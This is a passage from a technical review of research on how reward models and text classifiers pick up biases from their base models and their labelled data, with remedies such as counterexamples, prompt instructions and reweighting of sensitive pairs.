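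Mire and colleagues suggest that the accuracy gap arises partly because preference datasets contain little African American Language. On a scale where the human-written examples average 0.39, the datasets they could check average between 0.05 and 0.08. That is a claim about the labelled data, but the same variety is probably scarce in pretraining data too. Their lists of base models and datasets allow a rough comparison of the two influences:

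| Reward model | Base model | Preference data | Change in accuracy | Preference for mainstream English, human-written pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | Llama 3 8B | Ten datasets | −2 points | 0.05 |
| OffsetBias | Llama 3 8B | The same ten and one more | −5 points | 0.25 |
| RM-Mistral | Mistral 7B | One large mixture | −2 points | 0.08 |
| Gemma baseline | Gemma 2B | The same mixture | −2 points | −0.17 |

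Among models with the same base model, training on an extra dataset was associated with a larger loss of accuracy and a stronger preference for mainstream English, which suggests that the labelled data matters. The base model seems to matter too, since two models trained on the same data from different base models lost equal accuracy but had slight preferences in opposite directions. The training recipes may also have differed, so these four models don't support much stronger conclusions.

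Another pattern in the results suggests that likelihood may play a role. Five of the 17 models were trained with DPO and have no reward head. They score a response by how much DPO raised its likelihood, which removes much of any earlier preference for likely text. These five include four of the five models with the weakest preference for mainstream English on the translated responses, and the three with the strongest preference for African American Language on the human-written texts. However, they also differ from the other models in other ways, such as their training data. A proper test would take several base models, some pretrained with extra African American Language, fine-tune them all on identical preference pairs, and compare their scores with and without respellings.

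### A register preference without pretraining

An evaluator can favor a certain kind of author without any pretraining. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter that OpenAI used to choose web pages for GPT-3's training data. The filter is a logistic regression on words and short phrases and doesn't use a language model. Its positive examples come in equal parts from Wikipedia, books and web pages that were popular on Reddit, and its negative examples are random web pages.

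The filter scored 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food, after adjustment for length and pronouns. Articles that used "I", "we" or "you" scored about five points lower, and articles twice as long scored nine points higher. Articles from schools in urban, wealthy and well-educated areas also scored higher, though each effect was modest. Where local home values were twice as high, scores were one point higher, and all the school and neighbourhood characteristics together explained 14% of the variation between schools.

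The filter's scores had little to do with other measures of quality. It gave similar scores to news sites with good and bad records for accuracy. On 12,100 essays from an English exam, its scores barely correlated with the examiners' marks (0.12) but varied greatly with the essay question. It scored prizewinning poetry and plays lower than fan fiction.

The filter only adds up weights for words and phrases, so it has no representation of an author. Its preference for text that seems to be by an educated city journalist must come from the examples that its designers chose as positive and negative. If a reward model had produced the same results, they might have been read as a preference for that persona. Some of the human-like failures in the GENIES tests could also come from a sum of surface cues that looks like a persona from outside.

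To find out what pretraining adds, researchers could fine-tune a language model on the filter's training examples and compare the two classifiers on the school newspapers. If the language model favoured wealthy areas more strongly than the word-count filter did, even among articles with similar vocabulary, pretraining would be the likely reason. Replacing the positive examples with well-argued forum posts would show how much the preference depends on the designers' choice of examples. Pretraining and the designers' choice also affect each other, since a register that such a filter scores highly becomes more common in the next base model's corpus.

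### Which model wrote the response

In many preference datasets the authors are language models, and a reward model can learn to recognise them. Verhoeven and colleagues found this while studying which preference pairs reward models memorise. They used *counterfactual memorisation*, which compares a reward model's performance on a pair when it has trained on that pair and when it hasn't:

memorisation = average p(preferred beats rejected) with the pair in training − the same average with the pair held out

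For each dataset, 20 of the researchers' 25 reward models trained on any given pair and the other five did not. Suppose the 20 give the preferred response an average probability of 0.95, and the other five give it 0.40. The memorisation score is the difference, 0.55, so the models get this pair right mainly because they trained on it. A pair with averages of 0.95 and 0.90 scores 0.05, but so does a pair with averages of 0.45 and 0.40, which the models never learned. The researchers therefore analysed each average as well as the difference.

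They did this for two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment. PRISM has about 58,000 pairs from people in 38 countries, and the first responses in each conversation come from 21 different language models. Community Alignment supplied 137,000 pairs, but a single model wrote every response. It serves as a contrast because differences between its responses can't reveal which model wrote them.

To see what made a pair easy or hard, Verhoeven and colleagues trained a small network to predict the three quantities from properties of the pair. They then estimated how much each group of properties contributed to the predictions. These are the three largest contributions to predicting memorisation in PRISM, with the corresponding figures for the two averages:

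| Property of the pair | Pair in training | Pair held out | Memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models wrote the responses | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| How strongly the user preferred one | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.20 |

Which model wrote a response was the most important property on all three measures, even though the reward models received no model names and had to infer the writer from the text. When a response from a generally unpopular model beat one from a popular model, the reward models usually had to memorise the exception, and they did badly on similar pairs they had not trained on.

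The ranking depends on the measure of importance. As the only predictor, the writing model's identity explained 27% of the variance in performance on training pairs, 12% of the variance on held-out pairs and 2% of the variance in memorisation. The strength of the user's preference explained more in each case (36%, 30% and 21%). Identity seems to matter mostly in combination with other properties.

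This preference probably came from the labels. The reward models ranked the 21 writing models much as the users did, with a rank correlation between 0.81 and 0.85, so the two rankings agreed on the order of roughly nine in ten pairs. The labels could also have had an effect before reward training began, because Verhoeven and colleagues first trained the base model to imitate the responses that people had preferred, and it could have learned the popular models' style then. Pretraining may still have made those styles easy to recognise, but it doesn't seem to have determined which of them scored well.

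Some language models do write better answers than others, so a reward model that recognises a good one has learned something useful. Verhoeven and colleagues therefore seem too harsh in describing the writing model's identity as an artefact that tells a reward model little about human preferences in general. Recognising the writer does mislead the reward model when a usually good writer makes a mistake, or when an assistant in reinforcement learning copies the style without the quality. One could test whether a reward model follows style or content by having each language model rewrite another's answers in its own style with the content unchanged. The reward model's ranking would change if it followed the style and stay the same if it followed the content.

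The one-billion-parameter and three-billion-parameter Llama models gave similar results, but they belong to the same family. If reward models built on Llama, Qwen and Gemma were all trained on PRISM's labels but departed from the users' ranking in different directions, the labels could not explain the differences. Researchers have compared models this way for values such as agency and communion (roughly, ambition and warmth), but apparently not for types of author.

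## Values that reward models take over from their base model

Researchers can find out what a base model contributes to a reward model by training reward models from different base models on the same preference pairs, then comparing how they score the same answers. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, using words for things that people value. Their Llama-based reward model ranked words about individual achievement higher than their Gemma-based one did, and ranked words about relationships lower.

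### Scoring every one-word answer

Their method, *exhaustive token search*, comes from an earlier paper by most of the same researchers, *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They give a reward model the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and score every token in its vocabulary as the response. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens and Gemma's has about 256,000, including word fragments, emoji and pieces of code. Sorting the scores ranks every one-token answer, so the researchers don't have to guess which answers are worth testing.

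A developer used the same preference data to build two reward models, one on Gemma and one on Llama. The Gemma model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", while the Llama model gave its highest scores to variants of "Freedom".

Among ten reward models, whether two models shared a base model explained 27% of the variance in how differently they ranked the tokens. This may overstate the base model's influence, because when the researchers also controlled for each model's RewardBench leaderboard rank, the coefficient for rank was 0.69 and the coefficient for base model was only 0.05. But the two effects are hard to separate, because Gemma-based models ranked second, third and fifth.

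### Agency and communion

Psychologists often describe values along two broad dimensions. *Agency* concerns an individual's goals and abilities, and *communion* concerns relationships with other people. Christian and colleagues took their words from a dictionary that experts had compiled and validated for these dimensions. It lists many words as stems, such as "achiev", which the researchers completed by hand to get 963 words. (Completing them automatically would have turned "win" into "winter" and "wing".)

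The researchers tested ten leading reward models, six built on versions of Llama 3 and four on Gemma 2, with 54 prompts. The 27 positive prompts combine three adjectives ("greatest", "best" and "most good"), three endings ("ever", "of all time" and "in the world") and three ways of asking for a single word. The 27 negative prompts ask for the worst thing instead. For each reward model and prompt, they calculated the median rank of the agency nouns and of the communion nouns.

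On the positive prompts, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On the negative prompts, the pattern reversed. The averages were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d). If the ranks in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, a value drawn from the higher group will be higher than one from the lower group about 61% of the time.

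The difference is therefore a moderate and relative tendency. The ten top-scoring tokens for the Gemma-based models included an average of five communion words and no agency words. For the Llama-based models, the averages were 3.67 and 2.33, so communion words were more common than agency words in both groups.

The reversal on negative prompts makes it more likely that the scores reflect something like a value. A reward model that scored "freedom" highly only because it is a common word would also score it highly when asked for the worst thing in the world. A second dictionary, which covers five moral concerns, gave less consistent results. Gemma-based models ranked words about care higher on positive prompts and lower on negative ones. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the difference between the base models had the same direction on both kinds of prompt, as it would if some models scored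 those words higher regardless of the prompt.

These ten models differ in size, training data and training method as well as in their base. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones has more than eight billion.

### The same difference in the base models

If reward models inherit this difference from their base models, the base models should already show it. Christian and colleagues gave the same prompts to Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B and calculated the log-probability each model assigned to 82 nouns that are single tokens in both vocabularies. Both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained-only versions showed the same pattern as the reward models, including the reversal on negative prompts.

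The researchers also expressed the difference between two language models as a reward. They start from the formula for the best policy in reinforcement learning, which also appeared in the analysis of typicality bias. If p is the base model's probability for an answer and r is the answer's reward, the trained model's probability q is

q = p × exp(r / β) / Z

where β again sets the penalty for moving away from the base model and Z makes the probabilities of all answers add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

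r = β log(q / p) + β log Z

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so log(q / p) is enough to rank the answers. This works for any two language models with the same vocabulary, even if neither was trained from the other. If p comes from Gemma and q from Llama, log(q / p) is the *implicit reward* that would turn Gemma into Llama.

In practice, this score puts meaningless tokens at the top, because a ratio of two minute probabilities can be enormous. Christian and colleagues therefore multiply it by the average of the two probabilities, which gives the *mixture-weighted log-ratio*:

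½ (p + q) × log(q / p)

Here is the effect on two tokens with invented probabilities:

| Token | p (Gemma) | q (Llama) | log(q / p) | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Freedom" | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.32 |
| A stray piece of code | 0.000000000001 | 0.00000001 | 9.21 | 0.00000005 |

Neither model would ever answer with the piece of code, yet its unweighted score is ten times that of "Freedom". With the weighting, its score is about seven million times smaller.

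To check the measure, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma to answer such questions with one of ten words about authority, including "obedience" and "hierarchy". They then tested whether several candidate scores could recover the ten words by comparing the model before and after fine-tuning. The mixture-weighted score was among the best. They preferred it to an equally accurate alternative because swapping the two models only changes its sign.

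In a comparison of the small instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models, "Freedom" had the highest weighted score (0.50) of 85,517 shared tokens, and "Love" had the second lowest (−0.39), just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 models (up to 70 billion parameters) with Gemma 2 models (up to 27 billion), and the gap generally grew with model size. With the same Llama model, the score for "Freedom" rose from 0.50 to 0.83 and then 1.29 as Gemma went from two billion parameters to nine and then 27 billion, which means larger Gemma models gave "Freedom" a lower probability.

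Christian and colleagues suggest that agency and communion may be among the largest differences between the two families, but the weighted score is weak evidence for this. A token can reach either end of the ranking only if at least one model gives it a substantial probability, so the extremes mostly contain the models' usual answers to this one question. Llama also favoured the token "Friend", which fits poorly with agency.

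It is still unclear how this difference gets into a reward model, because a new head replaces the layer that produced the probabilities. The hidden state may encode how well an answer fits the question. If so, the head would learn to score that feature, since preferred answers usually fit better, and its scores would reflect any difference in how Gemma and Llama represent the fit of "love" and "freedom". Christian and colleagues did not examine the models' internals, so this explanation is untested.

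### Training on identical data

The controlled experiment removes most of the differences between the ten public models. Christian and colleagues trained reward models from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using LoRA, the Bradley-Terry loss and identical settings. They used the Skywork dataset, which has about 77,000 preference pairs, and subsets of 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from Unified Feedback. A reward model can also learn cues specific to its dataset, but here those cues were the same for both models.

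The Skywork models were saved every 1,000 steps, with 16 pairs per step, so the first saved version had already trained on 16,000 pairs. The gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based models was widest at that point, narrowed over the next few versions, and leveled off about a third of the way through training without closing.

The words whose scores changed most suggest that the labels were moving both models towards a similar ranking. The Gemma-based model's scores rose for agency words such as "choice" and fell for "neighbors" and "volunteers". The Llama-based model's scores rose for "families" and "marriages" and fell for "accuracy" and "decision".

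Larger datasets left a smaller gap, and the source of the data made little difference. Mitigating the gap between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 pairs. Clymer and colleagues' reward models learned from far fewer examples, about 650, but commercial developers can have many more than 100,000 pairs. The 100,000 figure is rough because the researchers seem to have trained only one model from each base on each amount of data.

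Larger preference datasets narrowed the gap more, which shows that the data contained some information about these values. If one pair in a thousand bore on whether agency or communion should score higher, a dataset of 13,000 pairs would contain 13 such comparisons, and one of 106,000 would contain 106. The number of such pairs doesn't explain why the gap in the Skywork run stopped narrowing before the models had gone through the dataset once. Perhaps the models already separated most pairs by a wide margin, so new pairs changed the weights less.

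Two other results show that 100,000 pairs is not a general threshold. In the first, a large gap remained between two public reward models, again built on Gemma and Llama, even though their developers had used more than 630,000 pairs. The developers had kept the original output layer and added a penalty that preserves the model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved the difference in values. Testing this would require training on the same data with and without the penalty.

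The reward models that Christian and colleagues built on Qwen2.5-3B favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based ones. The gap did not narrow at all during the Skywork run, and it persisted with 106,000 pairs. One-token answers can also be odd. For example, at the end of the Skywork run, the Qwen model's top answer for the greatest thing ever was "ERCHANTABILITY", a fragment of a word that appears in software licences.

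The earlier paper found similar patterns when it searched for high-scoring answers several tokens long, but those answers were also artificial strings. Christian and colleagues did not test whether the difference affects scores for ordinary responses of several paragraphs, and they did not train an assistant with these reward models. A preference for "love" over "freedom" as a one-word answer might have little influence on the score of a long answer about tax law.

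### Pretraining or instruction tuning

The experiment is strong evidence that the base model matters, but "base model" here means one that its developer has both pretrained and instruction-tuned. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, show how much instruction tuning can change the resulting reward model. They trained reward models on the same preference data, starting from successive versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The one that started from the pretrained-only version scored 72.9 out of 100 on RewardBench. Starting from a version with supervised instruction tuning raised the overall score to 84.2 and the safety score from 64.7 to 84.9. The overall score fell to 81.6 when the starting version had also been trained with DPO, and to 80.2 when it had then been trained with reinforcement learning.

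Those scores measure accuracy, so they don't show where a preference for agency comes from. The best evidence that it comes from pretraining is still that the pretrained-only versions of Gemma and Llama differ in the same way as the reward models. Christian and colleagues could test this further by training reward models directly from those versions.

Research on text generators also suggests that instruction tuning often builds on preferences from pretraining. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) studied 32 cognitive biases, such as judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. They tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose instruction-tuned versions had shown different biases. Each model was tuned on both models' instruction datasets, and each combination was run with three random seeds.

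The resulting models resembled each other more when they shared a pretrained model than when they shared instruction data. This can happen even when a bias isn't visible before tuning. On one test involving valid arguments, the original instruction tuning moved OLMo's score from 0.04 to −0.32 and T5's from −0.03 to 0.50, on a scale from −1 to 1. Itzhak and colleagues therefore suggest that pretraining creates latent biases that tuning brings out or modifies.

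Some biases come from tuning. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) reports that supervised instruction tuning roughly doubled the measured bias of Olmo-3-7B, from 17.8% to 35.8%. The tuned model's favoured answer more often matched the pretrained model's when the bias was deep by the paper's measure, while shallower biases more often reflected a change that tuning had introduced. The difference between Gemma and Llama might be a deeper bias, since it appears before instruction tuning and survives a good deal of preference training, but nobody has applied this measure to it.

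### Why the corpus is not isolated

Even if the difference comes from pretraining, the pretraining text may not be the cause. Gemma and Llama differ in vocabulary, architecture and training procedure as well as corpus, and OLMo and T5 differ in at least as many ways. Itzhak and colleagues considered pretraining one model on different corpora and then fine-tuning each version on the same instruction data, but thought this too expensive to be realistic.

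Christian and colleagues did not compare the corpora either. They measured how likely "love" and "freedom" were as answers to particular questions, not how often those words, or text about those values, appear in the training data. A model's probability for an answer can be a poor guide to the answer's frequency in that data, as Merullo and colleagues found with facts. The model that favors "freedom" as the greatest thing was therefore not necessarily trained on the corpus with more text about freedom.

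The earlier token-search paper comes closer to testing frequency, because it checked whether reward models give higher scores to words that are more common in English. All ten models did for prompts asking for the "best" thing, eight did for the "greatest" thing, and seven did for the "worst". Positive words tend to be common, so the paper then adjusted for each word's emotional tone. After that, the effect appeared in only two models for "best" and five for "greatest", but in eight for "worst".

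They liken this to people's tendency to prefer what they have often seen, and suggest that the base model's token statistics influence the reward. That is plausible, but a common word is also more likely under the base model and more natural as a one-word answer, so the result doesn't distinguish the effect of frequency from that of likelihood. General English word counts also can't explain why Llama and Gemma differ, because the counts are the same for both.

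Ahrabian and colleagues trained reward models from 40 instruction-tuned base models on the same data, and found that replacing a Llama 3 model with the best alternative of similar size improved performance by 3% to 14%. To estimate each model's pretraining mix and see whether it helps to explain such differences, they computed the average log-probability per token that the model assigns to documents from GitHub, books, academic papers, Wikipedia and a question-and-answer site. Adding these averages to a formula that predicts reward-model performance from benchmark results reduced its mean error from 3.2% to 1.7%.

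They treat a high average log-probability per token as a sign that the model saw such documents in pretraining. But this average is minus the logarithm of the perplexity, so it will also be high for a model that predicts that kind of text well for some other reason. The result could instead mean that better language models make better reward models.

### Classifiers built on partisan corpora

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, changed the pretraining text while holding almost everything else fixed. They continued pretraining separate copies of RoBERTa on four partisan corpora, after filtering out text that looked hateful: left-leaning news, right-leaning news, and posts from left-leaning or right-leaning Reddit communities. They then fine-tuned all the versions to detect either hate speech or misinformation, using the same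 labelled data and settings.

First, they measured how the extra text changed the model's political leaning. They gave it 62 political statements, each followed by "I <mask> with this statement", and compared the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "oppose" for the missing word. On a scale from −10 (liberal) to 10 (conservative), training on text from left-leaning Reddit communities moved RoBERTa's score on social issues from 2.97 to −3.03. Most of the other shifts were small. Increasing the amount of partisan text and the number of passes over it did not push the model steadily towards either extreme.

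The changes in the classifiers were smaller still. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Extra pretraining text | Hate speech against Black people | Hate speech against white people | Hate speech against men | Misinformation overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, left | 89.93 | 86.22 | 85.63 | 88.61 |
| Reddit, left | 89.84 | 85.13 | 86.20 | 87.84 |
| News, right | 88.81 | 86.35 | 86.93 | 86.51 |
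| Reddit, right | 88.03 | 86.86 | 83.69 | 86.01 |

The classifiers built on left-leaning text were one or two points better at detecting hate speech against Black people, and those built on right-leaning text were slightly better at detecting it against white people. The pattern doesn't hold for every group, since the best and worst scores for hate speech against men both came from classifiers built on right-leaning text. The researchers report that classifiers built on left-leaning text were stricter with misinformation from right-leaning outlets, and that those built on right-leaning text were stricter with misinformation from left-leaning outlets. But the figures for single outlets seem to rest on very few examples, because scores such as 96.30% and 82.35% match 26 correct answers out of 27 and 14 out of 17.

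The RoBERTa result is better evidence than a comparison of Gemma with Llama that a corpus's content can affect an evaluator. The Reddit corpora contain roughly 35 to 50 million tokens, about a thousandth of RoBERTa's original corpus, and training on them still had a measurable effect. But training on this text came last and took up to 20 passes, and the same text scattered through the original pretraining might have had less influence. The four corpora also differ in topic, vocabulary and register, so political opinion may not be the only cause.

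The same method could test the result for reward models. Researchers could continue pretraining one copy of a base model on text rich in agency and another on text rich in communion, with the texts matched for register and topic, and then train a reward model from each copy on identical preference pairs. Feng and colleagues needed only about 48 hours on a 16-GPU cluster for RoBERTa's extra pretraining. A model with two or three billion parameters would take longer, but far less time than pretraining it from scratch.

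### When the labelled data matters more

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*. They also fine-tuned RoBERTa, on two tasks in which classifiers treat groups of people unequally. One was to identify a person's occupation from one of about 400,000 online biographies. The other was to detect toxic comments among nearly 130,000 from Wikipedia discussion pages. Classifiers for this task often flag harmless comments that mention certain groups.

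Before fine-tuning, researchers added random noise to the pretrained model's word embeddings, applied a method for removing bias from them, or replaced all the model's weights with random ones. The unequal treatment mostly remained. Even a network fine-tuned from random weights treated the occupations in nearly the same unequal way as the pretrained one, with a correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.64 for the groups in the toxicity task. After the bias-removal method, the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography used "he" as one whose biography used "she".

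The researchers then estimated how much the inequality depended on the pretrained model's bias and how much on the labelled data:

| Task | Change in the pretrained model | Change in inequality | Change in the labelled data | Change in inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations | 0.3 in the log-probability gap between pronouns | 0.5% | 10% more "she" biographies in an occupation | 6.5% |
| Toxicity | 0.1 in the negative sentiment linked to a group | 3.7% | 10% more toxic mentions of a group | 6.3% |

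The ratio between the two effects depends on the units, but the changes in the pretrained model were not trivial. A change of 0.3 is about as large as the one the bias-removal method produced for nurses, and a change of 0.1 is one standard deviation. The labelled data clearly mattered more for occupations, and probably for toxicity too.

Steed and colleagues got a different result when they removed every comment that mentioned any of 50 identity terms, such as "gay" or "Muslim", from the toxicity training data. For a network without pretraining, the correlation between the original pattern of errors and the new one was only 0.09, compared with 0.93 for the pretrained model. The researchers suggest that the pretrained model had learned from the web how people use these terms, and that fine-tuning turned insulting uses into a sign of toxicity even though no labelled example contained the terms.

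This helps to explain the apparent disagreement. The same stereotypes occur in web text and in the labelled biographies, so either source alone can produce the inequality. Removing the stereotype from the pretrained model changes little if the classifier can relearn it from 400,000 examples. Once the labelled data no longer mentions a group, the pretrained model's associations have much more influence.

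Preference pairs probably fall between these cases. Few of them are likely to contrast love with freedom, so small datasets leave the base model's tendency largely in place and larger ones gradually correct it. On this account, Feng and colleagues' results are closer to Steed and colleagues' than the two titles suggest. Feng and colleagues trained their hate-speech classifiers on at least 76,000 labelled examples, and changing the pretraining text moved most of the scores for particular groups by only a point or two.

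The interventions also acted on different parts of the model. Noise and bias removal act on the word embeddings and may leave related information in later layers, where fine-tuning can still use it. Extra pretraining on partisan text can change every layer. If editing the embeddings doesn't reduce inequality, that is therefore weak evidence that changing the corpus wouldn't have either.

If labelled data overrides pretraining, pretraining should have the most influence when there is no labelled data. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) tested language models that had received only a prompt for their task. When the task was to work out whom a pronoun refers to, the correlation between a model's original gender biases and its gender biases on the task was at least 0.94. In question answering, the correlation was at least 0.98 for age and 0.69 for religion. These results are compatible with earlier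 work that found little transfer, although the paper presents them as a correction to it, because a prompt contains no large labelled dataset that could replace what the model already learned.

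## Choosing training data that picks out the intended feature

Labelled examples can override a base model's tendency to favour one feature over another, but only if some of the examples distinguish between those features. Developers can therefore influence what an evaluator scores by adding examples that the features would label differently, or by changing existing examples. The amount of added or changed data needed varies greatly between features.

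### Adding disambiguating examples

Clymer and colleagues tested the effect of a few such examples by fine-tuning LLaMA-30B as a reward model on 650 examples, with between 1% and 35% from the target task and the rest from the source task as before. For most pairs of source and target tasks, six target examples greatly changed the result. Accuracy rose substantially on the sycophancy test where the reward model trained on `alpaca_mmlu` had done worse than chance.

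This may make the repair look easier than it is. In the sycophancy data, the correct answers correlate perfectly with specific prompts, so six examples could have taught the reward model that cue instead of the intended feature. The reward model also kept favouring short responses on new pairs even when 65 of the 650 examples came from a dataset in which the longer response was always better, although its training loss had fallen almost to zero. Clymer and colleagues suspect that it memorised the exceptions instead of abandoning the rule, as Verhoeven and colleagues' reward models seem to have done with real human preferences.

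The feature-strength researchers added *counterexamples*, disambiguating examples whose labels follow the weaker feature, to their perfectly correlated datasets. For both fine-tuning and probes, the number of counterexamples mattered, not their share of the dataset. Lovering and colleagues and Warstadt and colleagues had reported shares, but each group used training sets of a fixed size, so their results don't show whether number or share mattered.

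The Bradley-Terry loss gives a plausible reason why the number should matter more. For the linear reward head that learned to rely mostly on politeness, the score difference on an ordinary pair was 4, which gives a gradient factor of 0.018. On a pair with a rude correct answer and a polite incorrect one, the difference was −3.2, which gives a factor of 0.96. Each of these pairs has about 53 times the weight of an ordinary pair in the gradient, so 50 of them outweigh 1,000 ordinary pairs. With 10,000 ordinary pairs, the score difference on those pairs would only have to grow from 4 to about 5.3 for the same 50 to balance them.

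In another experiment, the researchers added a third cell of the grid to the training data. For example, they trained a classifier on Spanish code and English prose as before, plus English code labelled as code, and tested it on Spanish prose. Across 663 pairs of features, adding the third cell moved nearly every classifier towards the intended feature, and in 69% of cases the classifier got the fourth cell right. Classifiers failed systematically once the competing feature was stronger than the intended one by more than about 12.7 *nats*. Nats measure log-odds, and each additional nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so 12.7 nats correspond to odds of roughly 330,000 to 1.

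Most of the failures involved safety behaviours such as lying. The competing feature also mattered, since a third cell barely helped when that feature changed the whole text, as leetspeak does.

Training data from three cells is still underspecified, which may explain some of the failures. The rules "code" and "code or Spanish" both fit all three training cells, but they classify Spanish prose differently. Cruz and colleagues' text generators had a similar problem with prompts that contained only the intended feature, a case absent from their training data. Developers should fill both missing cells when they can.

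### Naming the intended feature

Developers can also describe the intended feature in the classifier's prompt. The feature-strength researchers fine-tuned the model with their neutral prompt and with one that described the feature, then compared the results. For example, one instruction was to classify a passage by how many specific figures it used and to ignore everything else.

Naming a feature in the prompt moved the fine-tuned classifier towards it in the large majority of 1,326 tests, including most of those in which the classifier had favoured a competing feature. Naming a few of the strongest features made the classifier favour them less, perhaps because they had little room to gain. With the 27-billion-parameter model, naming worked well even for lying, which had been hard to teach with counterexamples.

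The instruction did little to improve the probes. The researchers put it before the passage so the model could use it while reading. This changed the model's answer, but the activations on the passage hardly changed.

A reward model falls between these cases, because it has a new head but fine-tuning can still change the layers below. The researchers did not test naming on a reward model. In the GENIES comparison, a probing method did worse with a prompt about following the instruction than with a plain prompt, so there is reason for caution. Naming is still worth trying early, since it takes almost no effort and the developer doesn't need to know what the competing feature is.

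### Finding the competing feature

Counterexamples do require that knowledge. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) automated the search for competing features in text classifiers. A language model reads unlabelled training texts and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for a text. The program keeps the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data. GPT-4o then edits texts to remove a pattern while preserving the correct label, and the program checks whether the classifier's probability for the label the pattern predicts falls.

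The last step matters because a pattern can predict the labels without influencing the classifier. Ravuru and Srivastava applied the method to BERT and RoBERTa classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. When the first sentence had a word like "always" and the second had one like "never", the odds of the associated label were ten times as high in the training data, yet neither classifier relied on this pattern. Of the ten patterns that passed the statistical tests, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six.

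They then retrained the classifiers to discount what the verified patterns already predicted. The best method raised BERT's accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0% on HANS, a test designed to expose reliance on shared words. For toxic comments, they used the patterns to build balanced groups of examples and retrained only the last layer. Accuracy on the group where BERT did worst rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, about as high as an earlier method reached with hand-labelled groups.

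Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the search, without the causal check, on the preference pairs in *RewardBench 2*. They found that length and formatting predicted the rejected response in one section, and that Markdown headers predicted the label in the section on factual accuracy. In the safety section, apologetic refusals raised the odds of a label 161-fold. This pattern may not be spurious, because refusing is often the right response to a dangerous request. Only the developer can decide which patterns are unwanted.

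The method can find only what a line of code can detect. Ravuru and Srivastava say it misses topic, style and shortcuts based on meaning, so it would also miss a persona unless the persona left a simple pattern in the text.

### Letting the model choose what to label

Another approach is to use the model to choose examples for people to label. In *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) used *uncertainty sampling*. They fine-tuned a pretrained model on a small labelled set, used it to classify a large unlabelled pool, and chose the examples for which its most probable label had the lowest probability. They labelled those examples, retrained the model and repeated the process.

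On the photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, uncertainty sampling mostly selected birds in front of the wrong background, although those photographs weren't marked as mismatched. Accuracy was 11 percentage points higher than with random sampling on a balanced test set, and 25 points higher on the mismatched photographs. Uncertainty sampling needed a fifth as many labels to match the final accuracy of random sampling. The reduction in labels was much smaller for text. When RoBERTa predicted the star ratings of Amazon reviews, random sampling needed 1.3 times as many labels as uncertainty sampling, and the gain in accuracy was about one point.

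Image networks with random starting weights gained nothing from uncertainty sampling, and sometimes did worse with it. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that pretraining helps because it makes both features easy to read from the activations. Linear classifiers supported this explanation, separating the four combinations of bird and background much better in the pretrained networks. Pretraining can therefore make a model more likely to rely on a competing feature, but it can also help the model find the examples that would correct this.

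However, uncertainty sampling finds examples where the features disagree only if the model is unsure about them. In the feature-strength experiments, fine-tuned classifiers often followed the stronger feature by 10 nats or more on such examples. Uncertainty sampling won't select a passage that the classifier is confidently wrong about. The method therefore seems best suited to features of similar strength, but a developer would need it most when one feature is much stronger. It also can't help if the unlabelled pool has the same gap as the labelled data, since it only selects existing examples.

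### Reducing the weight of sensitive pairs

Developers can also keep the same pairs and change how much each one counts. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, edited the preferred response in each pair by fixed rules that strip formatting, shorten repetitive text and neutralise a confident tone. During training, they measured how much these edits changed the reward model's score difference. The more a pair's score difference depended on style, the less that pair counted:

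weight = max(0.1, 1 − sensitivity)

Here, sensitivity is the average change in the score difference, plus a penalty if the rejected response scores higher than the preferred one after an edit. Suppose the preferred response leads by 2.0 points, but by only 1.4 when its headings and bold type are removed. The sensitivity is 0.6, so the pair counts for 0.4 of its normal weight.

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3 reward models on human preferences and tested them on RM-Bench, whose hard section contains pairs of responses in which style is a poor guide to quality. Accuracy on that section rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for the 8-billion-parameter model. Chance is 50%, so the smaller model went from choosing the worse response more often than not to performing roughly at chance. Its overall accuracy on RM-Bench rose by 4.1 points, and training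 took about 12% more computation. On RewardBench 2, the larger model's overall score hardly changed (67.9 to 68.0).

When Liu and colleagues calculated the weights once, before training, accuracy on the hard section fell to 38.5%, below that of ordinary training. A new reward head is randomly initialized, so its early sensitivity to an edit is a weak predictor of what it will later rely on. Adding the edited pairs to the training data as extra preferences also worked less well than using them only to measure sensitivity.

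Reweighting needs some pairs in which style does not explain the preference. If every preferred response is both correct and well formatted, and the reward model relies on formatting, reweighting will lower the weight of every pair, and none will train the model to score correctness instead.

### Training on ties

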